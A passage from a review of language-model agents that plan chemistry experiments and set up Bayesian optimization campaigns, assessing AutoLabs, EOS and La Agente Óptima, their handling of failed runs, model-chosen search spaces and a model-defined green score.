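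One request called for electrolyte solutions with small amounts of ethylene carbonate, which the robot would dispense from a 1% stock solution. To get 0.4% in a 500-microlitre vial, the robot has to add 200 microlitres of the stock. A planner that treats the stock as pure ethylene carbonate will calculate 2 microlitres, and the vial will end up with a hundredth of the intended concentration. GPT-4o made this mistake, even though the system prompt contains a rule about this kind of solution. The error would have been silent, since the robot would have run normally and the vials would have looked fine.

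Another request involved a 28% ammonia solution. The function that calculates concentrations reads the percentage from the chemical's name, but the planner entered "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia", so the concentration and volumes were wrong. Even a correct function can return a wrong answer if the model gives it the wrong input.

The scores have weaknesses. F1 penalizes harmless differences, such as adding water in two steps instead of one. The nRMSE pools milligrams of solid with microlitres of liquid, so a planner could leave 20 mg of a salt out of a vial without changing the score much. Both scores compare written protocols with a reference, so they do not show whether the chemistry would have worked.

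Many of the remaining mistakes involved settings the user had not specified. One request was for heating "overnight", with no mention of stirring, while the reference protocol specifies 480 minutes at 60 °C with stirring at 700 revolutions per minute. Planners often left out steps like these, which Panapitiya and colleagues attribute to missing detail in the system prompt, such as suitable shaker speeds.

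Having the planner check its own work helped. Seven fixed checks, such as those on units and waiting times, mostly improved the steps. An open-ended review by a reasoning model was better at correcting the amounts and cut the error by a third to more than half.

Human help had mixed results. When three data scientists with little chemical training answered the planner's questions, the protocols for the easier requests were worse than those produced with the automatic reply. An expert on the robot improved most of the protocols but overlooked some errors, including missing stirring commands and caps assigned to the wrong plate. Because only one expert took part, it is hard to know how typical this result is.

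Angelopoulos and colleagues rely more heavily on the laboratory's own software, EOS. When a scientist types a request, EOS generates a system prompt from its records of the available devices, the tasks each can perform and the permitted settings. The agent can call more than 40 tools. It writes the protocol as structured text, and EOS checks that the devices exist, the steps can run in order and the settings are within range. EOS returns all the errors together, and the agent revises the protocol until it passes or the agent reaches a limit on the number of steps.

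The main test used four requests to mix colours in a virtual laboratory. The agent's first attempt needed no correction in 63 of 65 trials, or 97%. In one failure the optimizer's code lacked an import statement, and in the other the protocol mixed the colours without fetching a beaker first. Each trial of the longest request took about three minutes and cost about 50 cents.

A request for a crystallization campaign went less smoothly. In fewer than 20 words, it asked the agent to optimize crystallization on a simulated copy of an existing platform. The original platform optimizes yield, purity and the removal of impurities. The agent's first attempt optimized only yield and varied the shaking speed, which the original keeps constant. Angelopoulos and colleagues reasonably blame the open-ended request more than the agent, but a user who didn't notice the missing objectives could have ended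 up with a high yield of impure crystals. When the researchers let the agent ask questions, it recognized that the request did not specify any objectives and asked about them.

In another test, the agent had to write a protocol for weighing a vial. Angelopoulos and colleagues counted all ten attempts as correct, but they note in their discussion of errors that the agent assumed the balance did not need zeroing. The high success rates therefore seem to be a better measure of whether a protocol is complete and runnable than of whether it includes everything a careful chemist would want. The agent more clearly saves effort, since entering the crystallization protocol would take at least 3,800 clicks and keystrokes by hand but about 140 when using the agent.

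### Campaign construction

Direct planning becomes laborious when a goal needs dozens of experiments, because the model has to write or choose each one. In campaign construction, the model instead sets up a Bayesian optimization campaign, as La Agente Óptima does.

The user talks to a *coordinating agent*, a language model that interprets the scientific goal and, later, the results. It passes the technical work to a *specialist*, a second model with a separate conversation. The specialist reads the interface descriptions of the optimizer and the laboratory platform, then writes a Python program and operating instructions. It tests the program on a throwaway campaign before handing it over, and keeps notes for later jobs on what it learned. The coordinating agent can open the code but normally doesn't, so its conversation stays focused on the chemistry instead of filling with hundreds of lines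 of code.

The coordinating agent then starts the program, which passes experiments and measurements between the optimizer and the equipment without a language model. The program therefore treats every experiment the same way unless somebody changes the code. On the flow reactor, a gateway also checks each request against the equipment's limits.

A service called BO-MCP, separate from both the program and the conversation, stores the state of the optimization, including the variables, bounds, objective, past results and suggested experiments. By default it uses BayBE for the calculations. If the program crashes or the conversation ends, a new program can resume the campaign using its identifier. When two programs try to update a campaign at the same time, the service accepts the first update and rejects the second, which prevents unnoticed overwrites. It also rejects a campaign that requires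 a feature the chosen optimizer lacks, rather than switching to a simpler method without notice. The service keeps a record of what happened in each campaign.

Experiments can take hours, so the program runs in the background while a monitor reads its output. The monitor filters out routine messages and wakes the coordinating agent when something needs attention, such as a failed measurement. The agent can then inform the user, have the specialist repair the program, revise the campaign or propose an experiment itself. It proposed one at the end of a campaign on droplet contact angles, when the operator had time for only one more measurement.

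Möller and colleagues compared this arrangement with three alternatives, using GPT-5.4 for all the agents. One test was an artificial function of six variables with many misleading local peaks and a maximum score of 1. The other used 1,728 stored reaction yields that BayBE's developers had used in their tests. Each arrangement had three runs per test and 60 experiments per run.

| Arrangement | Average final score on the artificial function | Runs that reached a 90% yield | Average cost per run |
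|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist writes the program | 0.770 | 3 of 3 | $1.61 |
| Main agent writes the program | 0.557 | 3 of 3 | $0.83 |
| Main agent calls the optimizer at every step, with no program | 0.319 | 3 of 3 | $1.42 |
| Main agent writes its own optimizer | 0.411 | 1 of 3 | $0.26 |

The third arrangement did worst on the artificial function even though it had access to the same optimizer as the first two, which supports taking the language model out of the repeated loop. The case for a separate specialist is weaker, because on the chemical data a main agent that wrote the program itself did about as well for half the price, and three runs are too few to tell which is better.

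The researchers also tried eight models as the specialist. Of 48 runs, 40 followed all the rules of the test, and seven failed because they did not keep to the budget of exactly 60 experiments. On the chemical data, the average best yield was 100% with GPT-5.4 but only 73% with DeepSeek V4 Pro. These averages come from three and two runs respectively, and Möller and colleagues had developed the system with GPT-5.4, which probably gave that model an advantage. Still, every specialist had the same goal and optimization service, but the models set up the campaign differently, and a poor setup seems to have lowered the yield.

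### A parameter space written by the model

Because Óptima relies on a Bayesian optimizer, its specialist has to turn the user's prose into the kind of specification a chemist would write by hand. For the flow reactor, the agent presented a table of seven variables with their ranges or options before the first experiment. With the same simple arithmetic as for the mobile robotic chemist in Liverpool, a reviewer could check whether the campaign might ever use a particular catalyst or a two-hour residence time.

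Direct planning produces nothing equivalent. An AutoLabs protocol gives the amount of every chemical in every vial, so a reviewer knows exactly which experiments come next. The reviewer knows little about later ones, because the protocol does not limit what the model will write in the next protocol. The laboratory's general rules, such as a maximum temperature of 180 °C, apply to every protocol, but they describe what the robot can do and are far broader than any one research goal. With Óptima, the reviewer knows what the whole campaign may try but not which experiments it will run.

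The Liverpool researchers wrote their own parameter space, so they knew that they had left out triethanolamine and why. A parameter space written by a model looks just as definite, but a chemist who asks Óptima for a better yield may not realize that the model made a choice about some ingredient or range.

The space also constrains the optimizer for only one campaign, and the coordinating agent can have the specialist write another campaign with a different space. In a computational search for laser materials, for instance, the agent expanded the candidates from 360 to 2,592 partway through. A reviewer who approved the first space would need to review the new one. In the future system that Möller and colleagues envision, the agent would define the search space, but the researcher would still state the constraints and the criteria for success in ordinary language.

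Óptima is therefore an author under the four degrees of delegation. The agent is also a picker when it selects the starting experiments or proposes one directly. Coscientist was both author and picker when it chose the reagents for its Suzuki reaction. None of these systems was a questioner in the tests described here, because people decided what to investigate.

AutoLabs users list the compositions they want, so the system mostly translates their design into steps, though it makes a small design decision whenever it has to choose a stirring speed. The agent in EOS only translates a request to mix cyan and magenta into steps, but it has to design part of the experiment when a request to optimize crystallization leaves the variables and objectives open.

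## When the model sets the variables and limits

A goal such as "find a liquid that spreads better on this surface" does not define a search space. Someone first has to decide which factors to vary, how to encode them, what range each can take, which combinations are possible and what to record when a run fails. In La Agente Óptima, a language model makes many of these decisions.

A few of these decisions have a right answer that anyone can look up. For the flow reactor, the operator's table allowed any light intensity from 0 to 100%. The laboratory software's description of the installed lamp listed only five settings (0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%), so the model used those. Other decisions are matters of judgment, such as whether to begin with the cheapest candidates.

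Impossible combinations can violate known or unknown constraints. *Anubis* (Hickman, Tom and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes known constraints, which researchers can state before a campaign, from unknown ones, which they discover only when an experiment fails. Whether a molecule can be synthesized is often an unknown constraint. In two of the three Óptima campaigns below, the optimizer wasted experiments because the specification omitted constraints that were known or could easily have been.

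### Laser molecules and the small-fragment rule

The first campaign looked for organic molecules that could serve as laser materials, using quantum-chemical calculations instead of laboratory experiments. Each molecule has the pattern A–B–C–B–A, with a core in the middle, a bridge on either side and a cap at each end. The published catalogues contain 42 caps, 68 bridges and 162 cores, giving 42 × 68 × 162 = 462,672 possible molecules.

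The model worked out the assembly rule from the catalogues, including the halogen atoms at which the fragments join. It then checked the rule against 1,129 reference molecules supplied by the user, and its versions all had the right connections. According to Möller and colleagues, an expert previously had to identify the rule, write a script and inspect the structures by hand. The reference molecules are only about 0.2% of the total, but a wrong rule would probably have failed on many of them, so this is good evidence that the rule is right.

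The model had no reference file for the next decision. The campaign began with 360 candidates, selected by a "small-fragment-first" strategy so that the calculations needed little computation. The model encoded them as three categorical variables (cap, bridge and core) and described each fragment by its size, composition and other chemical properties. After 16 successful calculations, it expanded the space to 2,592 candidates by taking the fragments found in the best compromises so far and adding others with similar properties.

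The small-fragment rule initially excluded more than 99.9% of the possible molecules. Larger fragments often have longer chains of alternating single and double bonds, which tend to change a molecule's colour and how strongly it absorbs and emits light. The campaign's goal was to optimize both properties, so the rule may have removed some of the best candidates along with the most expensive ones.

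The expansion may not have brought them back, because it favoured fragments similar to those that had already done well, all of which came from the small-fragment space. A large core unlike any of those fragments would have ranked low, however good its molecules might have been. Even the expanded space contained only about 0.6% of the possible molecules.

This also makes the results harder to interpret. According to the model's report, compact bridges recurred among the most promising candidates. That could be a real chemical pattern, but one would also expect it from a search that started with small fragments.

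The rule is defensible because the campaign produced only 38 successful results, so nearly all the molecules would have gone untested anyway, and large ones take longer to calculate. But the optimizer could have chosen its few experiments from a more varied set. Óptima's optimization service can draw a fixed sample from a space that is too large to list. Such a sample would also omit most molecules, but it would not systematically favour small ones.

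It is unclear who approved the rule. Möller and colleagues write that the operator kept strategic control over the budget and over expanding the search space. They do not say who proposed starting with small fragments, or whether a chemist considered what this would exclude.

### Rebuilding the space for metal-organic frameworks

A metal-organic framework is a porous crystal in which organic linkers connect metal-containing nodes in a repeating network. In the second campaign, the operator wanted frameworks with pores suitable for separating xenon from krypton. The brief listed nine network patterns, called topologies, and described each candidate as a topology, a node and a linker. One program built a computer model of each framework, and another measured the model's pores.

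The model excluded two of the nine topologies because they need more than one kind of node, and its script printed an alert saying so. For each of the other seven, it kept the six best-fitting compatible nodes, for a total of 40 different nodes. It also chose ten linkers of various lengths. It then treated topology, node and linker as independent variables, as the brief had phrased them, which gave 7 × 40 × 10 = 2,800 combinations.

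Only 420 of the 2,800 combinations of topology, node and linker (15%) could be built. A node fits a topology only if it has the right number of connections, and only 42 of the 280 pairs of topology and node matched. Each of those pairs could be combined with any of ten linkers.

Half of the campaign's 30 evaluations went to impossible frameworks, which the program scored as zero on both objectives. The optimizer adapted to these zeros. Only one of the first nine candidates was buildable, compared with 14 of the 21 it chose afterwards. But it used evaluations to learn what the model's script had already computed when selecting the nodes. A constraint in BayBE could have removed the other 2,380 combinations before the campaign began.

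When the operator asked whether to continue, the model advised against simply resuming, because half the evaluations had been invalid and the best result had not improved since the twelfth evaluation. It offered three options and recommended a new campaign restricted to compatible parts, which the operator chose. The new space had one variable, the choice among 109 buildable frameworks. The model carried over the 15 valid results, and all 50 new evaluations succeeded. The best combined score rose slightly, from 0.487 to 0.502, while the number of best available compromises between the two objectives grew from 7 to 12.

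Of the three campaigns, this one shows the clearest gain in flexibility. The operator only had to ask a question and choose an option, and the model wrote the new encoding and converted the old results. The session took 80 minutes and seven messages from the operator.

However, the new space excluded buildable frameworks as well as impossible ones. All 109 candidates had the same topology, a simple cubic network known as pcu. The other six topologies accounted for 360 of the 420 buildable frameworks in the original space, but the new space excluded them untested. In the first campaign, the 15 successful evaluations were all pcu frameworks, and the 15 failures were all mismatched parts.

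This may have limited the improvement. Möller and colleagues attribute the small gain to a chemical trade-off within a fixed topology, where linker length largely determines both pore width and pore volume, so improving one objective worsens the other. But only the new space required a fixed topology, and another topology might have offered a better compromise. Evaluating all 420 buildable frameworks would have tested this without an optimizer, in about 26 minutes at the campaign's average of 3.7 seconds per candidate.

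### Contact angle and the 180° entries

The third campaign used real liquids. The edge of a droplet resting on a solid meets the surface at a contact angle, which is smaller for liquids that spread more. The operator asked for a mixture of water, ethanol and the detergent sodium dodecyl sulfate (SDS) with a contact angle of 65° ± 1°. A platform called RAISE mixed each liquid and measured the angle from an image of the droplet.

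The initial space allowed up to 60% ethanol and 1% SDS, but the platform could not mix 60% ethanol. With two stock solutions, it could guarantee only half of each stock's concentration, which meant 50% for pure ethanol. The operator had not mentioned this limit in the brief. Möller and colleagues do not make clear whether the operator or the model chose the 60% figure.

The model selected two starting mixtures from the literature, which gave contact angles of 71.4° and 72.7°. The optimizer's first two suggestions brought the best angle down to 70.3°, and the operator approved ten more. One of these was 60% ethanol with 1% SDS, which the platform rejected. The model's program recorded every kind of failure as a contact angle of 180°, the theoretical maximum, so the optimizer received 180° as if it were a real measurement.

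A single entry like this can have a large effect. Suppose the surrogate model expects 71° everywhere, and the correlation between a mixture with 35% ethanol and the rejected one is only 0.1. The entry raises the prediction for the 35% mixture to

71 + 0.1 × (180 − 71) = 81.9°.

The real measurements reported from the session ranged from about 68° to 74°, so even a weak correlation is enough to make a good mixture look worse than anything the platform had measured.

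Rescaling can make the problem worse. Many optimizers, including the one Hickman and colleagues use, divide the results by their standard deviation before fitting the surrogate model. With five real readings near 71° and one entry of 180°, the standard deviation is more than 40°, so a real difference of 2° between two mixtures shrinks to less than 0.05 standard deviations.

The eight suggestions that followed all contained less than 20% ethanol, and none beat 70.3°. The operator then told the model about the 50% limit. After getting approval, the model lowered the bound and started a new campaign with the 13 valid measurements, leaving out the 180° entry. The optimizer soon suggested higher concentrations, and a mixture with 32% ethanol measured 68.6°.

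But the new program kept the old failure rule, so it recorded 180° when two more runs returned no angle. Both mixtures contained 30% to 36% ethanol, close to the best mixture so far. The liquids were fine, but the backlight had shifted slightly and the image software could no longer trace the droplet's outline reliably. The experimentalist worked this out but did not tell the model during the campaign. These entries were more misleading than the first because they marked two usable mixtures as the worst possible in the most promising part of the space.

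The model reviewed the results and identified the 180° entries as the problem. It proposed a third campaign with all 18 valid measurements and a new rule. Under this rule, the program would retry a failed measurement up to twice, then move on without recording an angle. The operator approved this proposal too.

| Stage | Ethanol range | Measurements carried over | New runs | Runs recorded as 180° | Best angle |
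|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original campaign | 0–60% | None | 14 | 1 | 70.3° |
| Corrected bound | 0–50% | 13 | 7 | 2 | 68.6° |
| New failure rule | 0–50% | 18 | 5 | 0 | 68.1° |
| Final experiment chosen by the model | 50% | – | 1 | 0 | 67.8° |

The best angle fell from 71.4° for the first mixture to 67.8°, still outside the target range of 64° to 66°. The later improvements may not be real, because RAISE measured one mixture three times during the session and got 73.6°, 73.4° and 71.4°. That spread of 2.2° is more than twice the drop from 68.6° to 67.8°. The model concluded that these ingredients probably could not reach 65°, and recommended repeating the best measurement before changing them. The repeat seems important because the conclusion was based on a single reading at the edge of the space.

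### What to record when a run fails

Failed runs are a routine problem in self-driving laboratories. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Otsuka, 2026) lists peeling films, short-circuited devices, failed analyses and unsafe operation among the typical cases. A peeling film provides information about the conditions that produced it, but a failed analysis may provide none about the sample.

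Óptima's programs had no consistent way of handling them. Across six campaigns, they recorded failures in four different ways.

| Campaign | Example of a failure | What the program gave the optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Laser molecules | The calculation failed | Nothing |
| Light-emitting molecules | The calculation ran out of time | Nothing |
| Flow reactor | The chemical analysis failed | Nothing |
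| Metal-organic frameworks | The parts did not fit together | Zero on both objectives |
| Cobalt catalysts | The structure calculation did not settle | A penalty of 100 on every objective |
| Contact angle, first two stages | The camera software found no outline | 180° |

The cobalt campaign had a similar problem to the contact-angle one. Its scores for electronic activity, one of four objectives, ranged from about −0.08 to 0.19 among the successful candidates, while a failure counted as −100. Eight of the 14 candidates failed, seven because the calculation did not find a stable structure and one because it ran out of time. The optimizer spent eight of its ten choices on the one type of linker that had produced a success, although that type made up only a quarter of the candidates. Möller and colleagues consider this the correct response to the data, and it was. But the data partly reflected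 which calculations were difficult, and the penalties caused that difficulty to be treated as evidence about the catalysts. The model afterwards correctly identified most of the failures as computational and recommended better starting structures instead of more optimization.

A milder approach is to score a failed run as the worst result measured so far. Wakabayashi, Otsuka and colleagues (2022) call this floor padding in *Bayesian optimization with experimental failure for high-throughput materials growth*, where they compared it with fixed penalties on two artificial test functions. A penalty of 0 gave faster early progress on one function and a penalty of −1 did better on the other, so neither was a safe choice in general. Floor padding made good early progress on both, though a well-chosen fixed penalty eventually did better on one.

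They also used it to grow thin films of a metallic oxide, scoring each film by a measure of its purity. One of the first five attempts did not form the right material, so they gave it a score of 13.1, the lowest among the other four. The best score rose from 33.4 in those first five attempts to 80.1 within 35 runs, a record for this kind of strained film. *Interpretable self-driving sputter epitaxy* (2026) describes a more recent self-driving laboratory that handles failed film growth in the same way.

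Floor padding would have done much less damage in the contact-angle campaign. If the worst real reading had been 73°, floor padding would have raised the prediction for the 35% mixture in the example above by only 0.2°. It would still have been the wrong way to handle the camera failures, because it would have counted two untested mixtures as poor ones.

Floor padding can also slow the search when the failures are real. Hickman and colleagues compared 11 strategies on four artificial functions with forbidden regions, running each strategy 100 times per function. With floor padding, only 3% to 9% of the experiments failed, compared with 28% to 56% for random selection. But it took longer to find the optimum than several other strategies did, especially where the optimum lay close to a forbidden region, because the penalty made the model predict worse results in the good region nearby. Fitting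 a second model to predict whether an experiment will fail, and considering only candidates with at least an even chance of success, worked better overall.

Giving the optimizer no information about failures was much worse. In these tests, 63% to 94% of the experiments then failed, because the optimizer kept suggesting the same impossible settings. In its last contact-angle campaign, the model adopted the rule of retrying a failed measurement and then recording nothing. That makes sense for a shifted backlight, but if a mixture could never be measured, the optimizer might keep suggesting it or one very like it. The campaign had no failures, so it didn't show how well the rule works.

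The right entry therefore depends on why the run failed, which the result alone may not show. In the flow-reactor campaign, the first experiment returned a yield of exactly zero. The reaction could have produced nothing, or the software could have missed the product's signal. At the operator's request, the model retrieved the raw spectrum and found no signal where the product should have been, so the zero was probably real. For the contact-angle failures, the model had only a missing value, since nobody had given it the camera images or told it about the backlight.

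### Choosing bad limits with and without a model

People make these mistakes too. The operator of the contact-angle campaign knew about the 50% limit but forgot to mention it, and a person filling in the bounds by hand could have made the same mistake. The operator of the flow reactor supplied a range of light settings that the lamp did not have, and the model corrected the range.

People also narrow search spaces for convenience. In an earlier study of the same oxide films, Wakabayashi and colleagues varied one growth condition at a time, and only within the range where the material was known to form. In 2022 they pointed out that the best conditions might lie outside such a space, and searched a wider one with three variables. The same criticism applies to the small-fragment rule in the laser campaign.

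None of this shows whether models choose better or worse limits than people do. To find out, researchers would have to give both the same goals and compare the resulting spaces. Hur and Lee (2026) plan a similar comparison in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, but they have no results yet. They propose an agent that uses knowledge of the field and the laboratory to remove impossible experiments before they are run. They intend to compare how often it proposes impossible experiments with how often human-guided design and ordinary Bayesian optimization do.

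The strongest argument for Óptima is that it recorded its campaigns in writing. The 60% bound was a number in a file, and the 180° entries were three rows in a table. Once the model had identified the false entries, it could delete them, keep every real measurement and continue without repeating an experiment. With direct planning, a language model might also conclude from a failed run that high concentrations of ethanol don't work. That conclusion could influence its later proposals without appearing as an entry somebody could correct.

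Still, nobody noticed for a while. The operator approved the experiments in small batches and also approved the corrected campaign, which still contained the faulty rule. The approvals covered the number of experiments and the new bound, but the failure rule was in the program's code. If the approval request had included the line "failed runs count as 180°", an experimentalist would probably have objected.

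The 180° entries were easy to notice because no real droplet in the session came close to that angle. But the choices to start with small fragments and to keep only one topology produced no failed runs or strange readings. Every result in the laser and framework campaigns could be correct without showing what the model had left out.

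## When the model sets the objective

A written goal sometimes specifies the objective. Cissé and colleagues gave their models a prose "experiment card" that described the Liverpool photocatalyst and ended with a request for the highest hydrogen evolution rate. A gas chromatograph can measure that rate, so the models had to find good mixtures but did not have to define "good". But no instrument measures greenness, so if the goal is greener conditions, someone has to define a numerical score for it. When a language model sets up the campaign, the model may define that score.

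### How "greener" becomes a number

Building a score means choosing which quantities to include, how to put them on a common scale and how much each should count. Suppose a chemist compares two light-driven reactions that give the same yield. Reaction A needs 3 equivalents of a reagent (three molecules for each molecule of starting material) and 20 minutes under the lamp. Reaction B needs 2 equivalents and 60 minutes. The chemist scores only the reagent and the lamp time, which leaves out solvent, toxicity and waste treatment.

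Equivalents and minutes cannot be added together, so the chemist expresses each as a fraction of its allowed range. If the allowed range is 1 to 5 equivalents, A's reagent penalty is (3 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.50 and B's is 0.25. If the allowed range for lamp time is 0 to 100 minutes, A's lamp penalty is 0.20 and B's is 0.60. The green score is 100 × (1 − the weighted average of the two penalties).

| How the chemist builds the score | Reaction A | Reaction B | Greener reaction |
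|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 65.0 | 57.5 | A |
| 75% reagent, 25% lamp | 57.5 | 66.3 | B |
| Equal weights, but a lamp range of 0 to 300 minutes | 71.7 | 77.5 | B |

A chemist who worries about electricity could defend equal weights, and one who worries about chemical waste could defend 75:25. The ranking flips once the reagent's weight passes about 62%, and the word "greener" doesn't specify whether the weight should be above or below that figure.

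The bottom row uses equal weights again, but the wider lamp range makes the same 40-minute difference count a third as much. When a score is normalized by the bounds of the parameter space, changing a bound also changes the objective.

### The green score on the flow reactor

Müller and colleagues connected La Agente Óptima to RoboChem-Flex, a flow reactor that pumps small slugs of liquid past a lamp and measures the product by NMR. The reaction in this campaign attaches a trifluoromethyl group (one carbon atom and three fluorine atoms) to the starting material. The reagent TFAA supplies the group, a pyridine N-oxide activates it, and a photocatalyst drives the reaction with light.

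The operator's brief made yield the primary objective and "a green metric of your choice" the secondary one, and asked the agent to justify its choice. The agent wrote this score:

G = 100 × [1 − (c + a + o + p)/4], where

c = (catalyst − 0.001)/0.003

a = (TFAA − 0.9)/2.6

o = (N-oxide − 0.9)/2.1

p = (light/100) × (minutes − 2)/88

The amounts of catalyst, TFAA and N-oxide are in equivalents, and light is the lamp's intensity in percent. Each penalty runs from 0 at the frugal end of the parameter space to 1 at the wasteful end. In experiment 17, for instance, the penalties were 0.085 for catalyst, 0.275 for TFAA, 0.258 for N-oxide and 0.082 for light. Their mean is 0.175, so the green score was 100 × (1 − 0.175) = 82.5.

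The agent then combined the green score with the yield Y, in percent, in a weighted geometric mean:

D = (Y/100)^0.8 × (G/100)^0.2

The optimizer chose experiments by their expected improvement in D. With these exponents, a 1% relative gain in yield makes up for a relative loss of about 4% in the green score. The weights affected how actual experiments ranked. Experiment 16 had a yield of 36.6% and a green score of 86.4, while experiment 14 had a yield of 32.7% and a green score of 97.3. Experiment 16 scores higher in D with the agent's weights, by 0.434 to 0.407, but equal weights would have put experiment 14 slightly ahead, by 0.564 to 0.562.

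Giving the four penalties equal weight builds a strong judgement about materials into the score. Moving the catalyst from its lower to its upper bound adds about 0.15 mg of a ruthenium catalyst to an experiment, while moving TFAA across its range adds about 37 mg. The score penalizes these changes equally, so it penalizes a milligram of catalyst roughly 250 times as heavily as a milligram of TFAA. That is defensible for a rare metal, but the list of catalysts also included a metal-free one, and the score gave no credit for choosing it.

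The formula also leaves out the solvent, which made up about 92% of the material in experiment 17. Every experiment used the same volume, so a solvent term would have lowered all the green scores equally. Still, a score of 100 overstates how good an experiment was. Experiments 7 and 9 both scored 100 because they used the smallest permitted amounts of everything and ran for the shortest permitted time, two minutes, but their yields were only 15.2% and 11.6%. The lamp ran at full power in experiment 7 and half power in experiment 9, which didn't affect their scores because p is zero at two minutes whatever the intensity.

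The agent told the operator that its score was not a formal measure of material use or life-cycle impact. Müller and colleagues point out that the score closely resembles ones operators had designed by hand for unrelated campaigns on the same type of platform. This suggests that the formula is conventional, but it doesn't show that the formula matches what this operator meant by "green".

The operator could have checked how the score worked, because the agent had described in words what it would reward before the campaign began, and the code was in the shared workspace. In the published transcript, which omits some exchanges, the full formula and the 80:20 weights first appear after 16 valid experiments, when the operator asks what the optimizer is "optimizing for effectively".

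### Which conditions were greener

The best of the six starting experiments gave a yield of 30.0%. Over the next 14 experiments, the optimizer raised the best yield to 48.5%, reached in experiment 17. The operator then asked it to optimize for yield alone, and the next experiment, number 21, gave 58.8%. The last two, experiments 22 and 23, gave 52.3% and 31.8%.

The agent said the green score had been limiting the amounts of reagent and catalyst. Experiment 21 did use 24% more TFAA and 51% more catalyst than experiment 17. But experiment 21 also scored higher under the old objective, with a D of 0.62 compared with 0.54 for experiment 17, so the optimizer might have reached similar conditions without the change.

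Müller and colleagues also calculated two standard measures of material use. Reaction mass efficiency is the mass of product as a percentage of the mass of starting material, catalyst and reagents. Process mass intensity is the mass of everything in the reaction, including solvent, per kilogram of product. They compared the agent's conditions with the best from an earlier campaign on the same reaction and platform, in which a person set up and supervised the Bayesian optimization.

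| Measure | Experiment 17 (yield and green score) | Experiment 21 (yield alone) | Best human-directed experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 48.5% | 58.8% | 70.9% |
| Agent's green score (higher is better) | 82.5 | 74.4 | – |
| Reaction mass efficiency (higher is better) | 18.0% | 19.6% | 15.3% |
| Process mass intensity (lower is better) | 67.6 | 56.3 | 49.0 |

The agent's green score ranks experiment 17 above experiment 21, but both standard measures rank them the other way round. Experiment 21 was therefore more material-efficient, even though the optimizer found it after the operator had stopped asking for green conditions. The scores disagree because the green score counts only what goes into the reaction, while the standard measures also count how much product comes out. A low yield wastes starting material, which the green score misses. Including yield in D partly made up for this.

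The human-directed result is the least green of the three when solvent is excluded and the greenest when it is included. It used 3.5 equivalents of TFAA, compared with 1.6 and 2.0 in the agent's experiments, which lowers its reaction mass efficiency. Solvent makes up most of the total when it is included, and the human-directed result then ranks first because it has the highest yield. Even with standard definitions, a chemist choosing the greenest of these conditions has to decide whether to count solvent.

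### Costs compared with the human-directed campaign

| | Human-directed | Agent-directed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments counted | 50 | 23 |
| Best yield | 70.9% | 58.8% |
| Starting material | 3.80 mmol | 1.50 mmol |
| Reagents and solvent | €229.56 | €98.00 |
| Electricity | €2.96 | €3.79 |
| Language model | – | €100.79 |
| Total | €232.51 | €202.58 |

Müller and colleagues report that the agent-directed campaign was 13% cheaper. The saving came from running fewer experiments, since the language model cost more than the chemicals. The human-directed campaign did better on yield. It had reached 63.9% after 18 experiments, when it had also spent €98 on reagents and solvent. It reached 70.9% at experiment 29, by which time it had probably spent about €140.

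The 13% saving also depends on which runs are counted. The agent's total covers only the 23 experiments in the final record, but the supporting information lists seven others. If each of those used the average €4.26 of reagents and solvent, the agent's total rises to €232.40, 11 cents less than the human-directed campaign. The transcript suggests that at least eleven runs were left out. The human-directed campaign may have had discarded runs too, and neither total includes the operator's time, which an agent is mainly supposed to save.

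The two campaigns also differed in their search spaces, starting experiments and length. Müller and colleagues accept that a single pair of campaigns cannot show which way of searching is better. In the human-directed campaign, the 63.9% came from the starting design, and the optimizer did not beat that figure until experiment 29.

### When old data survive a new objective

When the operator dropped the green score, the agent prepared a new campaign with all 20 valid results as its history and waited for approval before starting it. The agent could reuse the results because each record kept the conditions and the measured yield separately. It had calculated every green score from the conditions, so removing the score lost no information. A chemist who thought the formula was too lenient on TFAA could also have recalculated all 20 scores with other weights and refitted the surrogate model,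 without running the robot.

Old results are much less useful if the laboratory stores only a combined score. Suppose a campaign measures yield and purity but stores only their average. An experiment with 70% yield and 90% purity and one with 90% yield and 70% purity would both score 80%. A chemist who later cares mainly about purity can't tell from the record which experiment was better. BoFire avoids this problem by separating outputs from objectives.

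A new objective may also need a measurement that nobody took. RoboChem-Flex kept its raw fluorine spectra, so a chemist could search them later for another product that contains fluorine. A by-product without fluorine would not appear in those spectra, and nobody could analyse the liquid again because the operator had told the platform not to collect it.

Even complete records can be less informative under a new objective, because the old objective influenced which experiments the optimizer chose. The first nine experiments it chose for yield and greenness all used the lowest permitted amount of catalyst. Their yield measurements remained valid but gave little information about the effect of using more catalyst.

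Results also have to come from comparable experiments. After the 58.8% result, the agent continued overnight and into the next day. One run failed, and then five others returned yields of 54.5%, 0%, 0%, 45.8% and 0%. A technician later advised discarding everything from the failed run onwards, and the platform resumed with fresh stock solutions. The agent started another campaign with the 21 earlier results. The discarded yields were real readings, unlike the 180° entries in the contact-angle campaign, but the technician no longer trusted them. Although the objective had not changed this time and the raw measurements had been kept, they were not usable.

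### Learning an objective from written feedback

Some people can say which of two results they prefer, and why, but can't write a formula for that preference. *LILO* (Language-in-the-Loop Optimization; Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn such comments into numerical utilities for Bayesian optimization.

They separate what happens in an experiment from how much somebody likes the result. An experiment with settings x produces measured outcomes y = f(x), such as yield, cost and purity. A person would give those outcomes a utility g(y), but cannot write g down. The task is to find

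arg max g(f(x)), over all x in the parameter space.

Experiments provide information about f, and the person's comments provide information about g.

Before the first experiment, the language model asks the person about their general aims. The first batch of experiments is chosen at random. After each batch, the model receives the outcomes and asks further questions, two per round in the main tests. The person might answer that yield matters most but that anything below 95% purity is useless. The model then compares pairs of past experiments and marks which one in each pair the person would prefer, given everything they have written so far. A Gaussian process uses these choices to estimate a utility, with uncertainty, for every possible experiment, and a standard acquisition function picks the next batch.

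The conversion assumes that the probability of the model marking outcome y as better than outcome y′ is

Φ((g(y) − g(y′)) / (√2 λ)),

where Φ is again the area under the standard bell curve, and λ describes how unreliable the choices are. If the two utilities are equal, the probability is 50%. If they differ by √2 λ, it is 84%. Because the formula expects some choices to be wrong, one misread comment need not ruin the utilities.

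The language model marks the pairs again in every round. If the person writes in round five that cost matters more than they had thought, the model can re-mark experiments from round one to reflect this. The measurements stay the same, and only their utilities change. On the flow reactor, by contrast, the operator had to ask for a new campaign.

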